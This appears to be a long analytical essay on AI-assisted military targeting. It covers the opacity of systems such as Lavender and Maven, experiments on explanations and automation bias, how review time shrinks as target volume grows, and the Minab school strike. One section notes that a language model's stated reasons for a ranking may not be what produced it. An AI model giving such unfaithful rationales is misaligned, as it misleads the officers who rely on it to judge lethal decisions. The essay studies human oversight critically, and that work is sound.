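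| Image classifier | Developers know how they trained it but not what it learned to look for | Nobody can read the reason from the parameters, but a person can look at the image | One image, normally with a time and place, and thousands of older training images |
| Score for persons | Developers know which records go in, but training determined how much each one counts | The person's data resemble those of people whom analysts had labelled as militants | Many databases of different ages, and the analysts' old labels |
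| Language model that summarises intelligence | It generates text piece by piece, from the documents it receives and patterns learned in training | It supplies reasons on request, which may not be the real ones | Documents whose dates and doubts the summary may leave out |

The two older weapons do well on all three questions, but only for the part of the decision they handle. A Sidewinder pilot's belief that the heat source is an enemy aircraft comes from outside the missile, perhaps from a radar operator or a briefing that morning.

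A user can check an image classifier's answer against the picture without knowing why the classifier gave it, as with Maven's yellow box around a shed. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives the example of a person flagged as a threat when the video shows that the person is unarmed.

A score for a person doesn't come with a picture that an operator can check. According to Wood and colleagues, Lavender uses patterns of phone calls and messages, social media connections and frequent changes of residence. An officer could review all of these records and still not know whether the person is a fighter. Some of them also mean something different in a war, when frequent moves reveal little about a person because most of the city has fled its homes.

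Outdated entries, like the one for a barracks that has become a clinic, build up over time. Suppose that 3 percent of the buildings on a list change their use each year and nobody updates the list. After ten years the share of entries that are still right is:

0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74%

The rate is invented, but the problem does occur. According to Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain*, a commentator's newsletter, the building that American forces hit in Minab, Iran, in 2026 was still listed as a military facility in an outdated intelligence database.

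Language models add another step between the officer and the source. Wood and colleagues describe a product from the company Primer that, according to its marketing, filters intercepted Russian speech, translates it and condenses it into bullet points. They point out that a system that doesn't recognize a regional dialect could treat one of its harmless expressions as suspicious. An officer who sees only the English bullet point has no way to notice the mistake.

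### Explainable weapons and baffled crews

A system that is easy to explain can still confuse its users. Wood and Rebera borrow the sociologist Jenna Burrell's distinction between systems that are opaque in principle, which nobody can understand, and systems that are opaque in practice, which a particular user cannot understand with the knowledge and time available.

Phalanx is transparent in principle, but its crew may not have time to work out why it chose a target. Suppose the gun turns towards something they had taken for a friendly helicopter. To explain the choice, they need the object's speed and course and the limits now in force, which the previous watch may have changed. If the object is a missile flying at 300 metres per second, it will cover the last 1,500 metres in five seconds, before they can finish the calculation. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were in a similar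 position, because they could see a symbol on the screen but not the broad criteria that had produced it.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write that the Aegis system on the cruiser Vincennes correctly identified Flight 655 as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this identification. The official investigation supports only the narrower claim that Aegis had the right altitude and speed, and that the crew never concluded from them that the aircraft was an airliner. Better access to facts the computer already held would have helped the crew more than an explanation of how it worked.

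### The argument from opacity

Critics of AI targeting often treat opacity as disqualifying. An article in Responsible Statecraft about the 2026 war with Iran complains that the people supposedly in charge "cannot truly understand or explain those decisions". The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) is milder and wants armed forces to make explainability a priority again. Neither sets the argument out formally, but it needs roughly these premises:

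1. Before an attack, someone must have good grounds to believe that the target is lawful, and must do what is feasible to verify it.
2. If those grounds include a system's output, that person must be able to judge how much the output is worth in this case.
3. Judging this requires knowing why the system produced the output.
4. Nobody can know why an opaque model produced its output.

It follows that nobody may rely on an opaque model in deciding whom to attack.

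International humanitarian law includes a duty to verify targets, and it would be odd to accept that duty while letting officers rely on outputs they cannot judge. Researchers can probe models, so the claim that nobody can know why a model produced its output is somewhat too strong, but it is roughly true for an officer with a deadline. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether officers need to know the reason for an output to judge it.

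One reply is that tested performance can take the place of an explanation of a target choice. People rely on thermometers without knowing how they work, because the readings have proved right. If a detector has found tanks correctly in 95 of 100 comparable cases, that record is evidence about the next case, regardless of how the model works.

This is a good reply where testers can establish the truth and conditions stay similar. It is weak for scores like Lavender's, which can't be independently checked. A test result is also an average, so an officer can learn from it that one name in ten is wrong but not which one. An explanation might help identify it. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, adds that good performance applies only to the task that was tested. A system might guide weapons into enemy vehicles very reliably and never take account of the civilians standing next to them.

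Another reply is that people are opaque too. Kovite (2019), in *I, Black Box*, contrasts the demand for explainable AI with the limits of human deliberation. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a paper in which Zerilli and colleagues suspect a double standard, since people sometimes cannot give adequate reasons for their decisions either. An experienced analyst who says that a convoy "looks wrong" may be unable to say why. If that hunch is allowed to prompt a closer look, an AI system's unexplained score arguably should be too.

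But a commander can question the analyst, ask which report the hunch came from, and send someone to check it. One analyst's blind spot also affects only the cases that analyst handles, whereas a flaw in a model affects every case the model scores. The comparison with an analyst's hunch therefore supports using an opaque score as a lead, but gives much weaker support for using one as the evidence for a strike. Few armies would openly accept "it looked wrong" as the whole case for a strike.

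Wood and Rebera offer a third reply, that trained judgement can manage opaque tools. They argue that an operator can get to know a system as a handler gets to know a dog, by learning when it does well and which signs show that a task is beyond it. Their default is still not to deploy an opaque system. They think a commander should consider one when doing without it would exhaust her capacity for sound judgement, and when subordinates and more predictable systems cannot take on the work.

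The comparison with a dog fails in two ways. A handler finds out quickly whether the dog was right, but an officer who approves names may never find out, especially if nobody assesses the strikes afterwards. A dog's habits also don't change every 90 days, as a model's behaviour can when developers update it. Wood and Rebera themselves note that developers may replace a model before anyone has finished reviewing it.

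The replies succeed against the general argument, because knowing why a system produced an output is only one way to judge it. But they do not answer a narrower argument, that an output should not count as grounds for an attack if nobody can explain it, test the system against independent facts, or check the particular case by other means. A yellow box around a visible tank easily meets this standard, but a Lavender score does not if an officer accepts it after checking only that the person is a man, as in Abraham's account.

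### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Explanations are meant to help people accept more of a machine's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones. If an explanation leads people to accept more of both, it makes the machine more persuasive without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often participants switched from their first choice when an AI suggested a different one. The experiment was unrelated to war.

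| Participants and type of explanation | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI experience, text | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| AI experience, text | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| AI experience, bar chart | 53.0% | 59.0% |

Written explanations persuaded the novices almost regardless of whether the AI was right. Experienced users did better with text, but with bar charts they switched to wrong answers more often than to right ones.

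Other recent experiments mostly found similar results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction, then its explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not make them more accurate than the prediction alone had. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations from a language model increased confidence in its answers without helping participants tell right answers from wrong ones. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations increased reliance on the AI without meaningfully improving accuracy. They also made response times longer and more variable, which would be a serious problem in a command post.

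Two studies provide contrary evidence. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, without measurably reducing how often people overrode the AI when it was wrong. The gain is small and only just statistically significant. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with AI partners, and explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12 percent. That result is more consistent with the other evidence than it may seem, because a citation gives people something to check.

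Confidence scores have a similar record. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that the type of explanation made no difference to how sure people were of their decisions, but a display of high AI certainty raised their confidence from about 5.6 to 5.9 on a seven-point scale. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites an earlier study in which people trusted an AI more when it showed high confidence, with no evidence that their decisions improved. The usefulness of a confidence score is limited by how closely it matches the AI's actual accuracy.

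Few experiments have used soldiers. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 West Point cadets and 702 civilians of similar age and education seven or ten seconds to decide, from the shape of its wings and tail, whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as an AI or a human analyst, then offered an identification, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets switched in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser had been tested and 4.6 percent when it was still in testing, while civilians switched at similar rates for both.

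Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But they randomised whether the advice was right separately from the label, so the cadets could not use the label to judge whether a particular answer was right. The cadets responded sensibly to a claim about testing, and they would have responded the same way if the claim had been false.

The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians. For trials where the advice was wrong, the paper's statistical model estimates the rates at about 8 and 18 percent. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 percent correct in the practice rounds, while the civilians got 52 percent, which is close to guessing. The difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

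The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time, but this figure probably overstates their distrust. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four out of nine rounds, there should be about 524 trials, close to the paper's count of 516. That count therefore seems to include trials where the advice matched the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to switch.

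The largest military study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from software, especially when many civilians might be harmed. More detailed information removed this gap. The researchers found no automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement.

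That is a real problem for the assumption that officers will approve whatever the software proposes. It is less clear that the explanations helped. According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the second experiment showed three points of source data with each strike, so "explainable" here seems to have meant data origin, not the model's inner workings. Being willing to approve a recommendation also does not make it accurate, and an officer who has lost his aversion to it is worse off if it is wrong. An experiment also does not reproduce the pressure from superiors who want more targets by the evening.

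*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) describes an Australian experiment in which 81 trainee officers each watched 12 short clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops and decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried AI-style labels on people and objects, and some of those labels were wrong. The labels made no detectable difference. The full report, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), limits this finding to fairly simple situations in which people trust their own eyes.

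The result can reverse when people are less certain. The Houston Herald reports on two simulated drone-warfare experiments in which 558 participants trusted an AI too much even though it acknowledged its limitations. A warning about limitations may do little if it doesn't help people decide about the specific case. Giving them reasons against the AI's particular answer looks more promising. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which such counter-explanations reduced over-reliance compared with the usual explanations supporting the answer.

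### Why stated reasons may not be causes

An explanation can also give reasons that did not produce the output. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites work showing that plausible but incorrect rationales can manipulate people's trust. This can happen without anyone intending it.

One common way to explain a score is to remove one input at a time and record how far the score falls. Take an invented model with two yes-or-no inputs, each counting as 1 or 0:

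score = 40 + 50 × (changes phone often) × (moves house often)

A man who changes phones often and also moves often scores 90. Without the phone changes he would score 40, so the explanation attributes 50 points to them. It attributes 50 points to the moves for the same reason. But together they raised his score by only 50, and either one alone would have added nothing. An officer who reads "changes phone often: 50 points" will mistake the phone changes for strong evidence in their own right. Real models have far more inputs, which interact in ways that nobody wrote down.

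A language model's explanation is more generated text. If someone asks why building A ranks above building B, the model writes an answer that fits the question, the documents and the ranking it has already given. It could have written equally fluent reasons for the opposite ranking. Asking the model to write out its reasoning before it ranks the buildings helps somewhat, because the ranking then depends partly on that text, but the ranking may also depend on things the text leaves out, such as the order of the documents.

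An analyst can test a reason the model gives. If the model cites an intercepted call as decisive in ranking building A first, the analyst can remove the call and run the request again several times, since the output may vary by chance. If building A still comes first, the call was not needed for the result. The test takes time and requires the original documents and the same version of the model.

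### What a usable record would contain

Blanchard and Bruun argue that reducing the risks of decision support depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard its outputs. A consultation by the ICRC, the Red Cross committee, similarly stresses the uncertainties and assumptions that build up in the software, in its user and between the two. To challenge a nomination, an officer needs a record of it before the strike, and investigators need the same record afterwards. On the evidence above, it should contain at least:

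- **The claim**, in a form that could turn out false. "A signals unit uses the second floor" is better than "military site".
- **The evidence**, item by item, with the original source, the date of collection and the date when someone last confirmed it. Three reports that all go back to one intercepted call should appear as one source.
- **The software**, including the model version, the score, the cut-off in force that day and test results under similar conditions, or a note that there are none.
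- **The case against**, such as signs of civilian use, failed checks and sources that nobody consulted.
- **The review**: what the officer opened, for how long, and the officer's own assessment, written before seeing the score.
- **The decision and its result**, with the name of whoever approved the strike and what was later found at the site.

Much of this information is already in the systems, but an officer has to be able to see it. A forty-page record would help a hurried reviewer no more than a bare name would, so the first screen should show the oldest item the claim depends on and the best evidence against it. For a building, that might be a ten-year-old database entry beside a satellite image from last month showing a playground there.

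## Speed of attack, speed of target production and time to check

Reviewers can use a good record only if they have time to read it. Automatic guns and AI targeting software speed up different tasks. A ship's automatic gun shortens the time between detecting a threat and firing at it. Targeting software mostly shortens the time it takes to draw up a list of targets, which staff may finish long before anyone attacks those targets.

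### Who sets the deadline

For a ship under attack, the deadline is distance divided by speed. If a missile flies at 300 metres per second and the radar detects it 5 kilometres away, the ship has:

5,000 m ÷ 300 m/s ≈ 17 seconds

A missile three times as fast leaves the crew less than six seconds, and the gun needs some of that time to aim. If they spend ten seconds discussing whether to fire, the faster missile will hit before they finish, and the slower one will be 2 kilometres away. Extra staff would not help, so the crew have to do most of their thinking beforehand, when they set the gun's limits and choose its mode.

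A commander can usually take another day to check a barracks, because it is not an incoming weapon and, if it has stood in the same place for ten years, it will probably be there tomorrow. The attacker determines how long reviewers have for each target by choosing the date of the attack, the number of targets for the first night and the size of the staff.

Attackers have reasons to hurry. Air defences that survive the first night can shoot at aircraft on the second, and enemy commanders leave their headquarters once bombs start falling. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that American officials valued Maven's speed because it let them keep hitting Iranian forces before those forces could rebuild. But unlike the captain of a ship with a missile 17 seconds away, a commander planning an attack can weigh these reasons against the risk of bombing the wrong building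 and, for instance, attack 600 well-checked targets on the first night and leave 400 for the second.

Some targets have to be attacked quickly. A mobile missile launcher, for example, may stop, fire and drive off within minutes. According to Vision of Humanity, John Jumper, then head of the US Air Combat Command, said in 2000 that he wanted to destroy emerging targets within "single-digit minutes", so the ambition is much older than Maven. An alert from "Where's Daddy?" may be less urgent than it looks, because the man it tracks will probably be home again the next night.

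### How many targets the software produces

Published figures on output come from people in very different positions. Tech Brew quotes a former chief of staff of the Israeli military. In *Measuring the Machines that Kill*, Van Roo gives figures for Maven from public sources. He runs a defence AI company and worked on Project Maven from 2018 to 2020. GZERO Media (2026) interviewed Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about Maven.

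| Reported figure | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 targets a day, against 50 a year before | Former Israeli chief of staff, in Tech Brew | Targets an Israeli system could generate |
| 80 targets an hour, against 30 without Maven | Van Roo, for the period up to 2024 | Targets one senior officer processed |
| 1,000 decisions an hour | Probasco, August 2024 | A goal of army leaders |
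| 1,000 targets a day, or 5,000 with language models | Manson, in GZERO Media, May 2026 | Targets Maven could process |
| More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours | CSIS, 2026 | Targets struck on the first day of the Iran war |
| More than 13,000 targets in 38 days | White House, April 2026, in Klare | Targets struck in Iran |

The Israeli comparison is the most dramatic. One hundred targets a day is 36,500 a year, or 730 times the earlier output of 50 a year. Tech Brew does not name the system, but it is usually taken to be Gospel. The increase could mean that analysts had been overlooking thousands of military sites, or that the army began listing things it had previously left out, such as the homes of junior militants. In the second case, part of the increase came from a broader definition of a target, which the software only made practical to apply.

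Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour but had not measured that rate. Probasco says the decisions would include dismissing targets as well as choosing them. Vision of Humanity converts the goal into one decision every 3.6 seconds, which is correct for the whole organisation but not for each person. If 20 people shared the work, each would have 72 seconds per decision, which is still short but may be enough to dismiss an obvious non-target.

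Other figures measure how fast information travels. In August 2024, C4ISRNET reported that the 18th Airborne Corps could complete a "target pass" in under one minute. If a target pass means handing a target's details from one part of the force to another, the figure doesn't measure how long any review took beforehand.

The figures for Iran count actual strikes. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven Smart System, but does not show how it got the earlier number. It also cites an anonymous official in Manson's book who credited language models with a further fivefold gain. That matches the rise from 1,000 to 5,000 in the GZERO interview, so the two may be the same claim. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 RUSI commentary, states that the United States had not carried out precision strikes at this rate in its modern history.

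Over the 38 days, the American military struck an average of about 340 targets a day, a third of the first day's number. One likely reason is that staff had prepared much of the first day's list before the war.

### How long that leaves for each target

Suppose 20 people review targets for 12 hours without a break. Together they have 14,400 minutes.

| Targets to review that day | Average time for each | If two people must check each target separately |
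|---|---|---|
| 340 | 42 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 1,000 | 14.4 minutes | 7.2 minutes |
| 5,000 | 2.9 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

The number of reviewers used here is the size of the 18th Airborne Corps' targeting cell. The Pentagon does not appear to have said how many people reviewed targets in Iran.

Averages make the effect of volume look milder than it is, because targets differ in difficulty. Say that 80 percent are easy, such as runways, and take three minutes each. With 1,000 targets, the easy ones use up 2,400 minutes, and the other 200 can have an hour each:

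(14,400 − 800 × 3) ÷ 200 = 60 minutes

With 5,000 targets in the same proportions, the easy ones use up 12,000 minutes:

(14,400 − 4,000 × 3) ÷ 1,000 = 2.4 minutes

The list has grown fivefold, but the time to check each difficult target has shrunk by a factor of 25. A building that may have changed to civilian use since the last survey would now get less time than a runway.

Several people with different jobs also have to approve a strike, and the smallest group limits how quickly strikes can be approved. If there were 20 analysts but only four lawyers, each of 1,000 targets would get 2.9 minutes of a lawyer's time. In his earlier commentary for RUSI, Noah Sylvia doubted that a legal adviser rigorously examined every Israeli strike in Gaza, given how many there were, and suggested that legal advice might have been reduced to ticking "yes" or "no" against a permitted number of deaths.

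The calculation above applies only if staff review the targets on the day of the attack. If the same 20 people had spent 30 days on a list of 1,000, they would have had more than seven hours for each target. Careful checking is therefore possible even with a thousand strikes in a day, provided the list existed well in advance and somebody checked shortly before the attack for anything that had changed. The same-day calculation is more realistic for targets that the software proposes during the war.

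### The 20-second checks

Lavender has the shortest reported review time. The +972 report, which Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) excerpts, quotes a source who normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person Lavender had marked was male. According to the report, officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the software had chosen someone.

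This is one person's description of their own routine, though later accounts sometimes read as if it were an average. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* cites a 2023 Middle East Eye report in which an Israeli intelligence officer said that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". In response to the +972 report, the military said that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the legal definitions.

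Both accounts could be accurate, because the military's statement describes a rule and the source describes a habit. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds that the two sides partly agree, since both say that software gathers information for people to use. They disagree about whether anyone properly analysed the result before passing it to the strike team. Sylvia lists automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and tired analysts as likely reasons for such short reviews.

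Was a longer check really not feasible? At 20 seconds each, one person could get through all 37,000 names that Lavender reportedly produced in about 206 hours, or 17 shifts of 12 hours. At 15 minutes each, the list would take 9,250 hours:

9,250 hours ÷ (100 reviewers × 12 hours a day) ≈ 8 days

A hundred people could have spent 15 minutes checking each name in little more than a week. They would have needed access to the files and some knowledge of the armed groups, and 15 minutes might be too short to settle a doubtful case. But the war lasted many months, so the army could have found the time even if the list changed several times. If the account of 20-second checks is typical, the checks were short more because the army wanted to spend little time on each person than because it couldn't spend longer.

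Twenty seconds is also longer than the flight of the missile in the first example. A Phalanx crew can justify deciding that quickly because they may lose the ship if they wait, but an officer reviewing the name of a man who doesn't know he is being watched can rarely give a similar reason.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. It can lead someone to act on a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not point it out. An officer who accepts a wrong name after 20 seconds may have this bias, or may distrust the software but have no time to check further. More reviewers would help if the problem is lack of time, but an officer with automation bias would make the same mistake even with an hour to check.

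Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe a problem that is especially relevant to platforms such as Maven. Officers learn, sometimes painfully, to double-check what they are told, but they may stop if they believe that the system "already cross-checks everything". The software does compare many sources, but several of them may repeat the same old mistake.

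Manson told GZERO Media about an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first but came round to it. The targeter ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them. It isn't clear from the story whether the targets were wrong, and if they were all obviously tanks, accepting them quickly was good practice.

Experiments have not found that military participants accept whatever a machine proposes. The West Point cadets in the aircraft experiment seldom switched to wrong AI advice, although they had at most ten seconds to identify each aircraft, half the time the Lavender source spent on each name. The experiments with Israeli personnel and Australian trainee officers also found no sign of automation bias, but participants in the two drone-warfare simulations trusted the AI too much.

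Unlike an officer reviewing Lavender's output, the cadets and the trainee officers could see the aircraft or the approaching stranger for themselves. The cadets also answered before the adviser did, whereas an officer who starts with a name the software has already marked has no initial judgment of their own to defend. These experiments suggest that showing people the evidence before the recommendation could reduce automation bias, though they do not test that directly for targeting.

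Both experiments were also short. Each cadet judged nine aircraft and each trainee officer watched twelve clips, so neither experiment could show how people behave on the two-hundredth target of a shift. If an officer processes 80 targets an hour from software that is wrong once in 100 cases, a wrong target comes up about every 75 minutes, on average after 99 correct ones. Looking hard at each target will feel like wasted effort when almost all of them are correct.

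Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) objects that standard model tests reveal little about how people use the software under time pressure in a military hierarchy, where they may anchor on the first answer they see or gradually lose the skill to work without the system. It also warns that developers optimise many language models to keep users engaged, which can encourage deference. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think well-designed screens and operator training and certification could at least partly counter automation bias. They also cite studies in which people who relied heavily on AI tools scored lower on critical thinking, but this is a correlation, and weaker critical thinkers may rely on the tools more.

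### The case for speed

The simplest argument for faster software is that it can give an officer more time to decide whether to attack a fleeting target. If a launcher will drive away in ten minutes and gathering the data takes nine, the officer has one minute to decide. If the software gathers the data in one minute, the officer has nine. This helps only if the officer uses the extra time to think instead of firing sooner.

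The need for such strikes partly depends on earlier choices. Sylvia writes that after Israel had used up its prepared targets, it apparently moved towards striking new ones as they appeared. Armies often apply looser rules to these strikes, and staff have less time to estimate how many civilians would die. Producing targets quickly does not remove the pressure to strike this way, because an army that attacks the targets on its list faster also runs out of them sooner.

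Faster planning can allow strikes to be based on more recent information. The American air force and its partner services plan daily air sorties in a 72-hour cycle and lock the target list 36 hours before the strikes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that adding a target after that is difficult because it takes an aircraft from another mission, which then needs a replacement, and so on through the whole plan. Delivery companies solve similar problems continuously when urgent parcels arrive. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that software could produce a schedule in minutes, and that with human review and revision the step might take a few hours instead of the current 12 to 18.

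Those hours are spent matching aircraft, crews and weapons to targets, so saving them does not reduce the time for checking whether a target is lawful. A shorter cycle would also leave less time for a building's use to change between the last check and the strike. This argument is stronger than most claims about AI and speed, although Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco are describing software that does not yet exist in this form.

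AI tools can also speed up much of the routine work before a decision. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, told an interviewer in March 2026 that before such software, people spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. On this basis, CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces in the war against Iran, said that AI tools had cut work that took hours or days to seconds. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that he also insisted humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when.

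### Where the saved time goes

Cooper's assurance covers who decides but not how long they take. An army that gathers data faster can spend longer checking each target, attack more targets or employ fewer people. The public figures mainly document more targets and fewer people. Going from 30 targets an hour to 80 cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. The 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the output of a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000.

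Cukor's estimate can make either change look harmless or alarming, because nobody has published how long reviewers actually spend examining a target. If an officer once spent 3 percent of two minutes on analysis, that was under four seconds, and 45 seconds with the data already on the screen would be a great improvement. But 3 percent of the time of 2,000 people is the full-time work of 60, so if 20 people now do nothing but analyse, the total time for analysis has fallen by two thirds. Neither calculation is strong evidence, since Cukor was giving a rough impression of intelligence work in general and many of the 2,000 were probably not analysts.

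Some of the time analysts spend searching a database may be useful because it gives them a chance to notice that something is wrong. Van Roo points out that an analyst who clicks through the entries for a building can see that a field is empty or that an entry dates from 2013. A language model can answer a question about the same building in seconds, saving several minutes of searching, but its fluent answer may not mention that the information is missing or old.

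According to Manson in GZERO Media, the process has become so fast that the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list the same risk, warning that leaders who see how quickly the software moves information may underestimate how many people and how much time a difficult judgement still needs. Both favour wider military use of the software, so they have no obvious motive to exaggerate the danger, but they do not measure it. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, discussing Iran, told The National that approval could become "a mere formality".

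There seems to be no public evidence that any armed force has used the saved time for longer or better checks. Showing this would require data on how long reviewers had each nomination open before and after the software arrived, which sources they looked at, and how many wrong targets they rejected. A platform that handles both nominations and approvals could presumably record most of this. Van Roo proposes a controlled test that fixes the time available and compares the quality of targeting with and without a language model. He complains that AI companies test their models on everything from programming to trivia but have published nothing on how the models perform in targeting.

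On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The arithmetic of review time partly supports them, because the same officer's approval can be genuine at 340 targets a day and close to meaningless at 5,000.

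The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, the organisations most likely to know how many minutes an officer spends on a target.

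## The Minab school strike as a test case

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, American forces struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, a city in southern Iran, with Tomahawk cruise missiles. The school was next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The case is a useful test of claims about AI-assisted targeting because journalists and investigators have traced the targeting mistake through most of the steps from an old intelligence record to the explosion. However, much of what they found comes from anonymous officials, and the Pentagon has not published its own findings.

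The strike itself is well documented. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes* (2026), an activist outlet's article that quotes a UN fact-finding mission, describes seven detonation points across the school and the base. Two munitions hit the school a short time apart. The first hit the lower floor, and children then went upstairs, where the second killed many of them. Weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk, which only the United States fired in that war. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact.

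Counts of the dead vary. Iranian state media reported 182 dead, 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's July 2026 CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Minab's prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri, put the total at 156. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) breaks that total down into 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician, which adds up to 155. It also cites independent investigators who counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. In reports on the UN mission's findings, *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) gives at least 156 dead, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives 157. Some American reports gave higher figures, with at least 175 in Gizmodo's *Outdated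 Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* and over 170 in Klare.

The totals of 156 and 157 are probably the most accurate, because they come with a breakdown of who died. State media reported 168 children killed, which is more than either total for all deaths.

The missiles struck between 10.30 and 11.30 on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. The same mistake at night would probably have destroyed a nearly empty building.

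### A school in the target database

The school building had once belonged to the base. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes satellite images from 2013 in which the school and the base share a compound. In images from 2016, a fence separates them and the school has its own entrance. A 2018 satellite image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation.

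The American target database, MIDB, still listed the building as part of a naval facility. MIDB is overseen by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering changes by hand. An automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. Nobody had linked the tool to the target database, so the note never reached the commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its database entry.

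A better-connected system would very likely have helped at this point. The note never reached anyone who could have changed the entry, but software could have matched the two by their coordinates in seconds, leaving more than six years to act. A person would still have had to read the note and change the entry, and an analyst with thousands of such notes might have left this one in the queue.

Old imagery is less clearly to blame. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the pictures used for the target were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, when the fence had stood for about three years and the playground markings had been visible for at least one. Such pictures were recent enough to show a school. Either nobody looked at them closely, or people who expected a naval facility saw one, much as the crew of the Vincennes saw a fighter. Newer pictures might not have fixed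 either problem.

### The checks before the strike

The Pentagon's target-development platform warned its users that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was out of date. The New Arab, relaying an earlier CNN report, describes repeated alerts to re-verify old information. Cohen's sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

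A slower approach might have caught the mistake here. The entry had been wrong for about a decade, so a commander who postponed the strike by a day could have had someone check the site again. The target was a building, so it would still have been there a day later. Faster software would have helped only if the commanders had spent the saved time reviewing the warnings, but they reportedly bypassed the warnings to produce targets sooner.

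The warnings may also have been easy to dismiss because they were not specific. An alert about a record's age does not show what, if anything, is wrong with the record. Many other records were probably old too. The Decoder reports that target data in Syria in the mid-2010s were sometimes 10 or 20 years old. A commander who sees the same alert on hundreds of targets learns little about which of them is a school. This does not excuse bypassing the alerts, but it suggests that adding more of them would not have been enough.

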